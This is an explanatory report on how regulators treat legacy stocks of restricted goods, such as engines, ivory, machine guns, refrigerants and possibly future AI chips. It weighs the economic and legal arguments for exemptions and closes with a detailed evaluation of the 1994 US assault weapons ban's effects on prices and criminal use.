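# Grandfathered stocks in technology control regimes

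## What happens to existing goods when a technology is restricted

Grandfathering means exempting goods or activities that predate a rule from some or all of that rule. When a government restricts a technology that people already own, such as a gun, a refrigerant or a type of engine, it must decide what the owners may do with the units they have. All the units that exist on the day the restriction takes effect, most of them bought lawfully, make up the legacy stock. Past regimes have left this stock alone until it wore out, registered it and forbidden additions, bought it from its owners, or given up trying to control it.

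"Grandfathering" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, uses it for exempting units produced before a specific date from a new regulation, or holding them to a looser version of it. The review article *Grandfathering* (2019) uses it for any preference for existing users of a resource over newcomers, based on prior use. The narrow meaning usually fits guns, refrigerants and computers, because each has a date of manufacture and an owner.

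In December 2021 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, approved a measure requiring most newly made small engines, such as those in leaf blowers and lawn mowers, to be zero-emission from 2024. California needed authorisation from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which came on 6 January 2025, and CARB deferred full implementation to model year 2026, according to its *Small Off-Road Engine Regulations Frequently Asked Questions*. Manufacturers can still use emission credits to certify petrol engines through 2032. Congress may still undo the measure through a resolution introduced in August 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Providing for congressional disapproval under chapter 8 of title 5* (2026), which would overturn the EPA's authorisation.

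Under California's restriction on new small petrol engines, a landscaper who already owns a certified petrol machine may keep using, repairing, leasing out and selling it for its full useful life, subject to any local rules. CARB's *2021 Amendments to the Small Off-Road Engine Regulations* (2025) explains that shops may also sell off engines that manufacturers built under valid certificates. The cut-off date is the date of manufacture, purchase or registration that decides whether an item counts as old or new, and California uses the engine's model year. The announcement window is the time between the first credible sign of a restriction and its taking effect. In California it opened in December 2021 at the latest and lasted closer to four years than the two first planned, and anyone could buy a spare petrol blower during that time.

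### What an exemption can cover

An exemption can include any of six rights: to possess the item, use it, repair it, sell it, pass it to an heir, or import more items of the same age. Regimes differ a good deal in which of these they grant.

Canadian handgun owners keep far fewer rights over their existing goods than Californian landscapers, who keep nearly all of theirs. Under the national freeze, which Parliament has since written into statute, licensed owners may keep their registered handguns and use them for target shooting and collection. But they have lost almost every private buyer because, according to the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025), individuals can now acquire a handgun only if they are authorised to carry one for work or protection of life, or if they compete, train or coach in an Olympic or Paralympic shooting discipline.

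Britain also bans dealing in ivory, with exemptions, but the ban does not affect the right to own, give, inherit or bequeath it, according to the official commentary on the *Ivory Act 2018* (2018). Under the government guidance *Declare ivory you intend to sell or hire out*, owners who do not want to deal in a piece need not register it, so the authorities learn about an old carving only when somebody wants to sell it. Under the same guidance, buyers must check that a piece is registered or certified as exempt before taking ownership.

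A grandfathered stock can grow after a ban if old goods can still be imported. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 exempted guns that someone lawfully possessed in the United States on 13 September 1994. For magazines holding more than ten rounds, however, the law restricted only those manufactured after that date, as *Implementation of Public Law 103–322* (1995), from the Treasury's Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), sets out. A magazine made abroad in 1990 and still abroad in 1995 was therefore old enough to be exempt, though it had never been part of the American stock. ATF at first read the law as barring its import. Of the 129 people who commented on the rule, 52 objected, and others made the same argument in court. ATF reversed its position in July 1996, and its *Implementation of Public Law 103-322* (1998) confirmed that importers could bring in pre-ban magazines if they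 had a permit and evidence of the date of manufacture.

Repair can become a way to renew old equipment, though it seems the most harmless of the six rights. CARB lets manufacturers supply replacement engines for petrol equipment above 225 cubic centimetres, on certain conditions, so that owners can extend the life of their more expensive machines. This is a servicing exemption, which lets suppliers keep providing the parts or materials that old equipment needs. American clean-air law was stricter with coal-fired power plants. It exempted existing plants from the emission limits for new ones only until their owners modified them. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) describes a fierce and continuing fight over what counts as a modification.

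Rights can also depend on who holds the item. When the EPA cancels a pesticide's registration, the company that held the registration may have different rights from a farmer who still has some of the product. EPA's *Cancellation Order for Certain Pesticide Registrations and/or Amendments To Terminate Uses* (2025) lets everyone except the registrant sell, distribute or use existing stocks until they run out, provided they follow the old label.

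### The main answers

Legal scholars discuss these choices as transition relief, which is help for people whom a change in the law would otherwise hurt. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, distinguish letting people carry on from compensating them for having to stop. Huber similarly separates relief in time from relief in money, and adds that some laws give neither. Past practice falls into four categories, based on what happens to the goods themselves.

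Lawmakers can exempt the old stock and wait for it to wear out. Huber gives the example of someone who buys a new lawnmower and can count on using it for as long as she can keep it running, however strict the standards for later models become. Lawmakers usually exempt goods already in use because replacing or refitting them is expensive and seems unfair to people who bought them in good faith. The exemption can have an end date. American owners of underground storage tanks already in service by May 1986 had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and anyone who kept a substandard tank running after that risked fines of up to $11,000 a day.

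Regulators can let owners keep their existing items but require each one to be on a closed registry, a list of exempt items to which no new item may be added. US machine guns are the standard example. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, a registered owner may keep or transfer a gun lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Makers and importers can supply newer guns only to government bodies or to dealers as demonstration samples, except that makers may also export them. ATF must approve a form for each transfer of an older gun. With a registry, unlike a simple exemption, an authority knows of each lawful item and who is answerable for it.

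Governments can buy the stock back and prohibit it. A buyback programme pays owners to surrender items, and it is compulsory when keeping them becomes a crime. Australia did this with most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after 1996, and New Zealand did something similar in 2019. A government can also prohibit items without paying for them. Some have gone further, and Huber cites the US Superfund law of 1980, which made companies liable for cleaning up waste sites even where the original dumping had been legal.

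Governments can also release existing goods from control, usually because the goods have become too widespread or too ordinary for control to have much effect. The United States did this repeatedly with computers by raising the performance level above which an export needed a licence. Writers on transition relief say little about this option, presumably because it relaxes the rule for new goods as well as old ones.

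Regulators can combine any of the four with permitted sales, compulsory declarations, or both. Britain lets owners sell exempt ivory once they have registered it. An authority that runs a buyback can still license a few collectors to trade among themselves, and one that releases old computers can still require exporters to report where they send them. Nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors check that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, rely almost entirely on declaration. The state reports all the material it has and continues to use it.

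Most of the evidence comes from the regimes in the table. CFCs are refrigerants and propellants that governments phased out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. CITES is the treaty on international trade in endangered species.

| Regime | Cut-off date | What stayed legal | Who kept records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End of 1995 for most production in developed countries | Running old equipment; in the US, selling stockpiled or recycled CFCs to service it | Producers, importers and governments, by weight; no general register of equipment |
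| US assault weapons ban, 1994 | 13 September 1994 | Possession and sale; import of pre-ban magazines from 1996 | Licensed dealers; no federal register of owners |
| US machine-gun freeze, 1986 | 19 May 1986 | Possession; transfer with federal approval | A federal registry, gun by gun |
| Australian buyback, 1996–97 | None: the ban covered listed types of any age | Possession by narrow licensed groups, such as some farmers | State and territory police |
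| New Zealand buyback, 2019 | None: the ban covered listed types of any age | Possession by narrow licensed groups, such as pest controllers and collectors | Police, who had no register of most rifles at the time |
| Ivory | January 1990 for the international trade ban on African elephant ivory; national laws set their own dates | Usually possession; some sales of antiques and other exempt items | CITES authorities for cross-border trade; national registers in some countries |
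| Nuclear material | The day a state's safeguards agreement takes effect; age exempts nothing | Peaceful possession and use, under inspection | The state, with checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Export-controlled computers | None: a performance threshold that the US government kept raising | Unlicensed export below the threshold to most destinations | Exporters, and the US Commerce Department for licensed sales |

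### Chips already shipped

An accelerator is a chip designed for the computations used to train and run AI models. Governance features are functions built into such a chip, such as location reporting or licensing, that let an authority verify or enforce compliance with rules on its use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed an ambitious version in which each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor that inspects everything going in and out. The second processor could cap the size of a training run, refuse large computations to anyone without a current licence, or stop the chip from working if the owner failed to install a required update. If governments come to require such features, they will have to decide what owners may do with chips made without them, and they will face the same choices that legislators faced with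 rifles and refrigerants.

### Five points in dispute

How well each of the four answers works depends on factual questions, and people who have studied these regimes disagree about several of them.

One problem with exempting existing goods is telling them apart from new ones. A cut-off date is of little use if nobody can tell from the goods whether they were made before it. ATF dealt with this in 1995 by requiring marks on new items. Weapons made after the ban had to carry a stamp restricting them to police and government use, and since older magazines generally had no serial number, a serial number showed that a magazine was new. A gas cannot be marked this way. Where exempt goods can't be identified, newly made or illegal goods can be laundered, meaning passed off as exempt old stock. Cut-off dates also cause disputes where no physical object is involved. Masur and Nash mention tax and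 bankruptcy law, where the dispute is over whether a transaction closed before or after the rule changed.

The effect of legal sales is harder to predict from theory alone. Lawful trade in old stock might satisfy buyers who would otherwise turn to smugglers. It might just as plausibly help smugglers pass off their goods as legal and sustain demand that would have faded under a complete ban. The longest-running debate over these effects concerns ivory.

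Counting existing goods matters most to regimes that rely on declarations. An inspector can check that a declaration is correct by examining the items it lists. To check that it is complete, the inspector must search for unlisted items that the owner may want to hide, some of which may have been made decades before anyone kept records for this purpose.

People may stock up on a good between the announcement of a ban and the day it takes effect. If they do, the legacy stock will be larger than officials expected when they drafted the rule, and a generous exemption will cover the extra units too. The size of this surge, and whether it mostly brings forward purchases that people would have made anyway, varies with the good and the length of the warning.

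How long existing goods continue to matter after a restriction depends on how durable they are. The retirement rate is the share of a stock that is scrapped, destroyed, lost or abandoned each year. A stock that loses 10% of its remaining units each year halves in under seven years, while one that loses 1% takes about 69 years.

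## The case for exempting existing goods, and the case against

Applying a new rule to an existing machine usually costs more than designing a new machine to meet it, and often achieves less. Shavell (2008) built the main economic defence of exemptions on this point in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. The paper starts with a factory that fitted a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules of the time. A better and cheaper scrubber has since come on the market. Anyone building a new factory should install it. The owner of the old factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove the old one and perhaps alter the building, and the public would gain only the extra pollution that the new scrubber catches. If that gain is worth less than the cost of switching, the firm should keep the old scrubber.

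In Shavell's numerical example, a firm has a safety device that holds the risk of an accident to 7%. If an accident would do $700,000 of harm, the expected harm is $49,000. A new device that costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5% would lower the expected harm to $35,000, but the total with the price of the device would be $55,000, so the firm should keep the old one. If an accident would do $900,000 of harm, the best new device costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4%. The total cost of switching, including expected harm, is then $58,000, compared with $63,000 for keeping the old device, so an exemption would be a mistake.

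In general, exemption is the better choice when

*c* + *t* − *s* − *m* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *h*

Here *c* is the price of the new precaution, *t* the cost of changing over, *s* the resale value of the old precaution and *m* the upkeep it would have needed. The risks of an accident with the old and new precautions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *h* is the harm from an accident. The left side is the cost of the change, and the right side is its added benefit over past compliance.

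The argument applies only to precautions that last. An existing firm can start inspecting its tanks for leaks more often at the same cost as a new firm, so it doesn't need an exemption from a rule on inspections. The argument also doesn't always favour a permanent exemption. Under a new rule that houses must stand 50 feet from the road, Shavell would let an existing house at 30 feet stay there indefinitely, because moving it will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly aesthetic. The case for exempting an old coal plant weakens over time, because the plant becomes more expensive to maintain and pollution control improves.

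### Law as a risk like any other

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about the law is much like other uncertainties investors face. Governments don't normally rescue a firm when a new technology makes its product obsolete, and Kaplow thought they generally shouldn't rescue one that loses from a new law either, because relief weakens the incentive to anticipate legal change. A buyer who knows that the law will spare whatever he already owns has no reason to ask whether it is about to change. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, is more cautious about recommending any one policy, but points out that legal change also produces windfalls, and that people who want relief for the losers say little about taxing the winners.

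Owners who fear a change in the law could insure against it, if such insurance were available. Kaplow (1992), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, assumed that it was and found government relief inefficient, even if insurance makes people less careful. In practice, almost nobody sells this insurance. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, looked through insurers' product lists and the standard textbooks and found only scattered exceptions, such as cover against expropriation by foreign governments.

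Shavell attributes the lack of insurance against new laws to the fact that a new law hits all the policyholders at once. An insurer with $1 billion of cover against car theft, at a 1% risk for each car, could hold $12 million in reserve and be almost certain of meeting its claims. The same amount of cover against a ban would need the full $1 billion. Masur and Nash emphasize the difficulty of pricing such a policy more. Under either explanation, the lack of insurance somewhat weakens Kaplow's argument, and Shavell concludes that new standards should be somewhat softer than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation suggests. In 2008 he had still cited private insurance as a reason for governments not to pay compensation. The lack of insurance probably matters more to a household with one expensive item than to a company whose shareholders can spread their money.

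Shavell replied in 2008 that regulated firms have little need to look ahead. A factory owner who fitted a scrubber did so because a regulator required it, and the regulator could have allowed for future changes when setting the standard. On this view, Kaplow's criticism applies mainly where owners pay for the harm they do, through strict liability (liability without proof of fault) or a pollution tax, because an exemption would then excuse them from part of that payment.

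This reply is weaker for goods that no rule covered when people bought them, because buyers were free to choose and their expectations about the law could have affected what they chose. Shavell concedes in a footnote that regulators leave some risky behaviour uncontrolled and that exemptions can influence that behaviour.

Legal scholars Richard Revesz and Allison Westfahl Kong combined Shavell's and Kaplow's positions in 2011. They agree with Shavell that retrofitting an existing plant can cost far more than building a new one to the same standard, a point they think most earlier writers had neglected. They also share Kaplow's view that owners should have a reason to prepare for stricter rules, which they think Shavell had neglected. They object that lawmakers usually choose the best standard for new plants before deciding what to do about old ones. A strict standard combined with a generous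 exemption can discourage people from building new plants, which leaves few plants for the standard to govern. Lawmakers might do better with a milder standard for new plants and a narrower exemption for old ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine does harm worth 10 a year unless it has a certain safety feature. Leaving interest aside, building the feature into a new machine that will run for ten years costs 15 and prevents harm of 100, for a net gain of 85. Retrofitting an old machine that has four years left costs 60 and prevents harm of 40, for a net loss of 20. A rule requiring the feature should therefore apply only to new machines.

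The result depends on the cost of retrofitting. If adding the feature to an old machine cost 15, as it does for a new one, every old machine should have it, since four years of use would still prevent harm of 40. Shavell accepts that where owners took no earlier precaution, the new one brings its full benefit, and only the extra cost of changing over can justify an exemption. In this example, retrofitting an old machine costs 45 more than including the feature in a new one.

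| Change to the example | Cost of retrofit | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4 years × 10 = 40 | −20 |
| The old machine has 7 years left | 60 | 7 years × 10 = 70 | +10 |
| The harm is 20 a year | 60 | 4 years × 20 = 80 | +20 |
| A cheaper retrofit becomes available | 30 | 4 years × 10 = 40 | +10 |

Retrofitting would break even if the machine had six years left instead of four, if it caused harm of 15 a year instead of 10, or if the retrofit cost 40 instead of 60. Smaller changes can also be enough in combination. With five years left and harm of 13 a year, the retrofit prevents harm of 65, which is more than its cost of 60. The remaining life is the least reliable of these numbers, because an exemption can itself lead owners to keep old machines running longer.

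Regulators also have to work with averages. If the typical retrofit costs 60 but some owners could do it for 30, a blanket exemption excuses people who ought to comply. Sometimes an authority can't tell old machines from new ones and must apply the rule to all or none. With these numbers, a universal rule gains 85 on each new machine and loses 20 on each old one, so it is worth having if there are fewer than 4.25 old machines for every new one. Shavell thinks this problem helps to explain why laws change less often than technology does.

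Kaplow would object that the calculation starts too late, on the day the rule arrives. The feature would have cost only 15 when the owner bought the machine. A buyer who expects no exemption, and who thinks the chance of a rule is above one in four, does better to pay 15 at purchase than to risk paying 60 later. But buyers who are sure of an exemption will not pay for the feature, however likely the rule is.

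But the threat works only if buyers believe it. If most of them ignore it, lawmakers will later face machines that each cost 60 to fix, for a benefit of only 40, and will be tempted to exempt them. Kaplow (2003) stresses that the analysis depends on such assumptions, including whether people know the government's policy on old investments in advance and whether the government will follow it consistently.

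A charge avoids the dilemma, at least in theory. If owners had to pay 10 for each year they ran an unmodified machine, they would pay 40 in charges and skip the retrofit. The machines would stay unmodified, as under an exemption, but the owners would bear the cost of the harm, and buyers who expected the charge would have a reason to pay for the feature at the start. Shavell argues more generally that under strict liability and pollution taxes, owners take their past investments into account without any exemption. But the authority must find the owners and estimate the harm, which would be difficult with privately owned rifles.

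### Notice, retroactivity and compensation

Legal arguments for exemption, such as fair notice, concern what a government may fairly do to people who obeyed the law. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), which Shavell quotes, the US Supreme Court said that people should be able to know the law and act accordingly, and that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted." Kaplow finds arguments from expectation circular, because people can reasonably expect the law to protect their investments from change only if it normally does so, and whether it should is the question in dispute. People also know that laws change, in some fields very often.

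Strict retroactivity means changing the legal status of something already done, as the Superfund law did with past dumping. A ban on keeping an item doesn't do this, since it penalises only people who still have the item after the ban begins. The owner may see little difference. In Kaplow's example, an investment pays off evenly over thirty years, and a tax change that applies only from the second year on still affects twenty-nine years of returns. But that makes retroactivity a poor general argument for exemption, because almost any new rule reduces the value of something people bought earlier.

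American owners have a more specific argument based on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, observe that even unsuccessful or merely threatened claims can put considerable pressure on lawmakers, because the owners' grievance looks legitimate. An exemption largely removes the grievance, since the owners keep their property.

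### Withdrawing an exemption: *Duncan v. Bonta*

From 2000 California banned the sale of magazines holding more than ten rounds but let people keep those they already had. In 2016 voters approved a measure that ended this exemption, making possession illegal from July 2017. Several owners and the California Rifle & Pistol Association sued, in the case now called *Duncan v. Bonta*.

A federal district court found the ban unconstitutional in September 2023. On 20 March 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld it 7–4. The majority held that magazines are accessories, not "arms", and that even if they were arms, the ban would fit the country's history of weapons regulation, according to the NRA Civil Rights Defense Fund's *Duncan et al. v. Bonta*.

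The Ninth Circuit paused its ruling in April 2025 to give the owners time to petition the Supreme Court (California Gun Rights Foundation, *CGF Supports Ninth Circuit Order to Stay Mandate in Duncan v. Bonta*, 2025), and they petitioned that August. SCOTUSblog's *Duncan v. Bonta* lists their two questions: whether the Second Amendment allows a ban on possessing such common magazines, and whether a state may dispossess people of lawfully acquired property without compensation.

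Nearly ten years after the vote, owners still hadn't been required to give up their magazines. According to *Will SCOTUS Take a Gun and Magazine Ban Case*, a February 2026 article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, they will have to if the Supreme Court rejects the case. They could then permanently alter the magazines, hand them to the police, move them out of state or destroy them. These options complicate the claim for compensation. The state isn't acquiring the magazines for its own use, and owners who alter them or store them elsewhere keep something of value, though those who surrender or destroy them lose them without payment.

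In late 2026 *Duncan* appears to be on hold pending two other cases. On 30 June the Supreme Court agreed to hear challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois (Quinn, *Supreme Court takes up challenges to AR-15 bans*). It set the argument for 2 December (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026, *Supreme Court tackles its latest gun controversy*).

In August, the magazine owners' lawyers, Michel, Barvir and colleagues (2026), urged the Court in *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* to take *Duncan* without waiting until it had decided the rifle cases. They pointed to a new conflict between appeals courts, created on 17 July when the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's magazine ban by ten votes to five and rejected the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The petition was still pending on 4 September, when the California Rifle & Pistol Association mentioned it in a brief in the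 rifle cases (CRPA, 2026).

The rifle cases could largely settle whether states may ban large magazines, but they might not settle whether a state that does so must pay existing owners. The question of payment matters more for other technologies, because people who own old engines or refrigerants can't appeal to the Second Amendment.

### Buying consent

Exemptions also help laws pass. Owners of existing goods know what they stand to lose, and many already belong to trade associations or clubs that can lobby for them. Many future buyers of the new, regulated version don't yet know that the rule will affect them. Huber notes that the targets of environmental regulation can often shape it to suit themselves. Shavell acknowledges that self-interest is probably a significant reason exemptions are so common, since established firms can benefit from one without appearing to oppose reform.

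In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Revesz and Jack Lienke explain how an exemption can split an industry. Firms that have finished growing accept strict rules for new plants because the rules make it harder for competitors to enter. Younger firms that plan to expand may still object, but the industry's opposition is weaker than it would have been without the exemption.

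Granting exemptions to win consent rewards those who caused the problem. A utility with many uncontrolled coal plants gets a larger exemption than one with few, and a newcomer that has never polluted pays the full cost of control. Revesz and Lienke add that sheltering investors from new rules can lead them to overinvest in harmful activities that are not yet regulated. Shavell's model has the same weakness, because the prospect of an exemption can draw firms into a harmful business early so that they qualify. This objection is stronger against exempting a company that knew of the harm and expected a rule than against exempting a household that bought a refrigerator without knowing that its coolant damaged the ozone layer.

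It is also unclear how often lawmakers need to exempt existing goods to pass a law. Two years after the Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing plants from federal emission limits, Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which set standards for both existing and new sources. Existing facilities had five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as that for new sources. Revesz and Lienke credit these standards with eliminating the vast majority of water pollution from point sources, such as factory discharges. The Clean Water Act is good evidence that Congress could regulate existing plants in that period, though it doesn't prove that the Clean Air Act would have passed on the same terms.

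Owners keep lobbying after they win an exemption, to preserve and extend their advantage, as Revesz has argued with both Lienke and Westfahl Kong. Revesz and Lienke would have accepted a full exemption for old power plants if it had ended on each plant's thirtieth birthday, about as long as anyone expected a coal plant to last when the law passed.

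## Exempting old stock and waiting: the 1994 US assault weapons ban

For ten years from 13 September 1994, US federal law banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of semiautomatic assault weapons, except for those that people already lawfully owned. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and then loads the next one itself. Congress banned 18 models and variations by name, along with revolving-cylinder shotguns. It also banned other semiautomatics with two or more features from a list, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount on a rifle. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), the main study of the ban's results, puts the number of banned models and variations at 118.

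The same law banned the transfer and possession of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. A magazine is the container that feeds rounds into a gun. Large magazines fit many ordinary pistols and rifles as well as assault weapons, so this part of the law affected far more guns. By most estimates, assault weapons made up about 2% of the guns used in crime before the ban, while guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26%.

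Congress exempted roughly 650 firearm models by name, in addition to the items people already owned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Assault Weapons Ban*. To win votes, the bill's supporters gave up several provisions. One would have required registration of later sales of pre-ban guns, and another would have extended the ban from exact copies of prohibited models to "substantial substitutes".

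### Dating a magazine

Only new large magazines needed a serial number, so the statute (reproduced in Justia's *1996 US Code*, 1996) created a presumption that a magazine without one was legal to possess. If a defendant claimed that a magazine was exempt, the government had to prove that it wasn't. This protected honest owners, few of whom would have kept a receipt for a magazine bought in 1988. It also protected anyone who made a magazine in 1997 and left off the number, unless prosecutors had other evidence of its age.

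ATF required importers to provide evidence of a magazine's age. An importer could, for example, certify under penalty of perjury that a foreign arms supplier had held the magazine by the cut-off date, and attach supporting documents. But as Koper and colleagues point out, American officials could hardly know for certain when a foreign factory had made a magazine.

### The theory behind waiting

A ban that exempts existing stock can still reduce crime if that stock becomes scarce. Koper and colleagues expected the supply of banned guns and magazines to shrink in the long run and prices to rise. Some criminals would then be unable or unwilling to pay, and others would give up searching. Owners tempted to sell to prohibited buyers at a premium could get a good price from lawful buyers instead. Criminals who already had one of these guns might carry it less, for fear of losing a valuable gun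 to the police.

Criminal use would probably fall fairly soon after prices rose, because many guns used in crime are recent purchases, but it was much less certain when prices would rise. They would stay flat as long as the exempt supply met demand, and could even fall at first if manufacturers had made too many guns before the deadline. Legal guns that closely resembled the banned ones would also delay the shortage, as would military surplus magazines that fitted civilian rifles.

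The exempted stock was large from the start. Americans owned about 1.5 million assault weapons in 1994, and industry sources put the supply of large magazines at 25 million or more in 1995. The magazine figure may well be too low, because a national survey found about 25 million guns equipped with magazines of ten rounds or more, and many owners presumably had spares.

### Prices and output

As Congress debated the bill in 1994, dealers and collectors bet that assault weapons would become valuable, and advertised prices rose by up to about 50%. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice their 1989–93 annual average that year. The leading American makers had produced about half a million assault weapons over those five years, so the surge probably added at least 100,000 guns beyond a normal year's output, or about 7% of the exempt stock. The extra supply ended the speculation, and by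 late 1995 or early 1996 advertised prices were back near their earlier levels.

Koper and colleagues tracked prices over a longer period, using annual figures from a standard price guide to compare the banned guns with similar legal ones. The price of assault rifles rose 16% from 1993 to 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then returned to its old level in 1996 and stayed there through 1999. The average annual price of assault pistols barely changed after inflation. But the cheap handguns that criminals often use fell 13% in price between 1994 and 1999, so assault pistols became more expensive relative to the alternatives.

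The researchers collected nearly 2,000 price listings for magazines from distributors' advertisements in the trade paper *Shotgun News* between 1992 and 1998. Handgun magazines more than doubled in price from 1993 to 1995, and in 1998 they still cost nearly 80% more than before the ban. Rifle magazine prices rose by over 40% in 1994 but were back to roughly their old level by 1998.

### What criminals used

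Koper and colleagues measured criminal use mainly through the guns police recovered. They used shares rather than totals because gun crime was falling throughout the period for other reasons. Nationally, assault weapons fell from 5.4% of the guns police asked ATF to trace in 1992–93 to 1.6% in 2001–02.

That 70% drop almost certainly overstates the change. Police used to trace assault weapons more readily than other guns, so as they began tracing everything, assault weapons' share of traces would have fallen even if criminals had used them as often as before. The 1995 figures are more convincing because total trace requests fell only 6% that year and tracing habits were probably stable. Requests to trace assault weapons fell 19%.

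Local police records avoid most of this problem. The next table compares the years up to 1993 with periods from 1995 onwards, except in Boston, where the later period is 2000–02.

| Place and guns examined | Assault weapons as a share of guns | Guns with large magazines as a share of guns |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered guns | 1.88% to 1.25% (−34%) | 13.5% to 12.4% (−8%) |
| Baltimore, violent crimes only | 2.1% to 1.24% (−41%) | 14.0% to 14.4% (+3%) |
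| Miami-Dade, all recovered guns | 2.53% to 1.71% (−32%) | No data |
| St. Louis, all recovered guns | 1.33% to 0.91% (−32%) | No data |
| Boston, all traced guns | 2.16% to 0.60% (−72%) | No data |
| Milwaukee County, murder cases | 5.91% to 4.91% (−17%) | 20.9% to 32.4% (+55%) |
| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska, serious crimes | 3.57% to 2.13% (−40%) | Handguns only: 26% to 22% (−15%) |

Assault weapons fell as a share of crime guns in all six places, by 17% to 72%. The Milwaukee and Anchorage samples each contained fewer than thirty assault weapons, and neither result is statistically significant. In St. Louis, the decline disappears if only guns linked to violent crime are counted, though that sample is just as small. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a decline in all six scattered places, and none had a clear downward trend before the ban.

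Most of the decline came from assault pistols. Evidence on assault rifles is mixed, partly because police records often don't show whether a rifle was a banned model or the legal version that replaced it.

The use of large magazines in crime did not decline in the same way. In Milwaukee, the share of guns in murder cases that had large magazines rose by half. In Baltimore, the share among guns used in violent crime did not change, and the dip in Alaska was too small to be statistically significant. Louisville's records began only in 1996, and the share there peaked in 1997 and then held steady.

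### Why the results differed

The price theory only partly explains these results. Criminal use of assault pistols fell even though their prices had hardly changed, and criminal use of large handgun magazines did not fall even though their prices had doubled.

For the pistols, the likely explanation is that collectors and speculators had bought up the surplus. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impact of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, had already concluded from the early data that collectors and dealers held most of the old guns, at least for the time being. A gun stays out of criminals' reach for as long as a collector keeps it, even if it has not worn out. The pistol makers' output of modified, legal versions also fell sharply after the ban, and Intratec, whose pistols were the assault weapons most often used in crime, closed after 1999.

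Large magazines were cheap enough that doubling their price probably mattered little to anyone who could afford the gun. In 1992–93, a TEC-9 pistol cost about $260 in a shop, while advertised prices for its magazines holding 30 or more rounds averaged $16.50.

There were about seventeen exempt magazines for each exempt assault weapon, and the magazines fitted guns that remained legal. Intratec replaced the TEC-9 with the AB-10 ("after ban"), which lacked the threaded barrel and barrel shroud but took the same 32-round magazines. Guns sold with large magazines had also become much more popular just before the ban. Among handguns acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% had magazines of ten rounds or more, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier. Many of these newer guns were probably still reaching criminals through resale and theft in the late 1990s.

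Imports of pre-ban magazines, which ATF allowed from July 1996, enlarged the stock further. About 4.7 million arrived between 1995 and 2000. Koper and colleagues calculate that these could have replaced 19% of the magazines on the 25 million guns that had large magazines in 1994. By 2000 importers had permission to bring in another 42 million or so, though some may have asked for more than they could find.

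But imports can't explain why criminal use of these magazines didn't fall in the first few years of the ban. Only about 720,000 were imported from 1995 to 1998, less than 3% of the original supply, and criminal use was already steady or rising. Nearly 3.7 million arrived in 1999 alone, but criminal use did not jump afterward. The magazines already in the country were apparently enough to sustain it.

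Substitutes also reduced the ban's effect on assault weapons, but even counting the modified legal versions, assault weapons' share of crime guns fell by 24% to 60% in most of the places studied. The exception was Milwaukee, where it rose by 2%. Rifle buyers accepted the legal versions more readily than pistol buyers did, and by 1999 manufacturers were making more AR-15-type rifles than in 1994. Some substitutes were imported, and in April 1998 the Clinton administration banned imports of 58 rifle models that could take large military magazines. Police requests to trace these rifles had been climbing, but they fell 30% between 1998 and 2002, while requests for all guns rose by almost a fifth.

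The lack of sales records made it harder to keep exempt guns and magazines away from criminals. Licensed dealers had to check a gun buyer's eligibility and record the sale, but they kept no records for magazines. Private owners could sell guns or magazines without a federal check or record, whereas every transfer of a registered machine gun needed federal approval. Missing records also limited research. Few police departments noted the size of the magazine in a recovered gun, and Koper and colleagues could not determine whether criminals had acquired their large magazines before or after the ban.

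### Whether ten years was long enough

The researchers became less confident that the ban had reduced violence as they gathered more data. In 1999 Roth and Koper thought the law might have contributed to a fall in gun murders. They estimated that murders in 1995 were about 7% lower than earlier trends predicted. For this estimate, they assumed that criminals were using both assault weapons and large magazines less, but later data on magazines undermined that assumption. In 2004 Koper and colleagues wrote that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decline in gun violence.

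They also thought it too early to call the ban a failure. Congress had exempted millions of guns and magazines, so any benefit would come slowly, and they believed the effects were still unfolding in 2004. A few figures from the ban's later years support this view. In Baltimore, the share of all recovered guns that had large magazines was 24% lower in 2002–03 than in 1993, although there was still no decline among guns used in violent crime. In Milwaukee, 11% of a small sample of murder weapons from 2000–01 had large magazines, down from 19% before the ban, but because of missing records the later figure could have been as high as 17%. Congress then let the law expire, and manufacturers could again sell both the guns and the magazines to the public.

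The case against waiting is that the stock was too large and too durable for ten years, or perhaps even twenty, to make much difference. If Americans scrapped, lost or broke 2% of their large magazines each year, a stock of 25 million would lose about 4.6 million in a decade, and the imports of 1995–2000 alone would have replaced all of these. If importers had used the rest of their permits, the stock would have been far larger when the ban ended than when it began.

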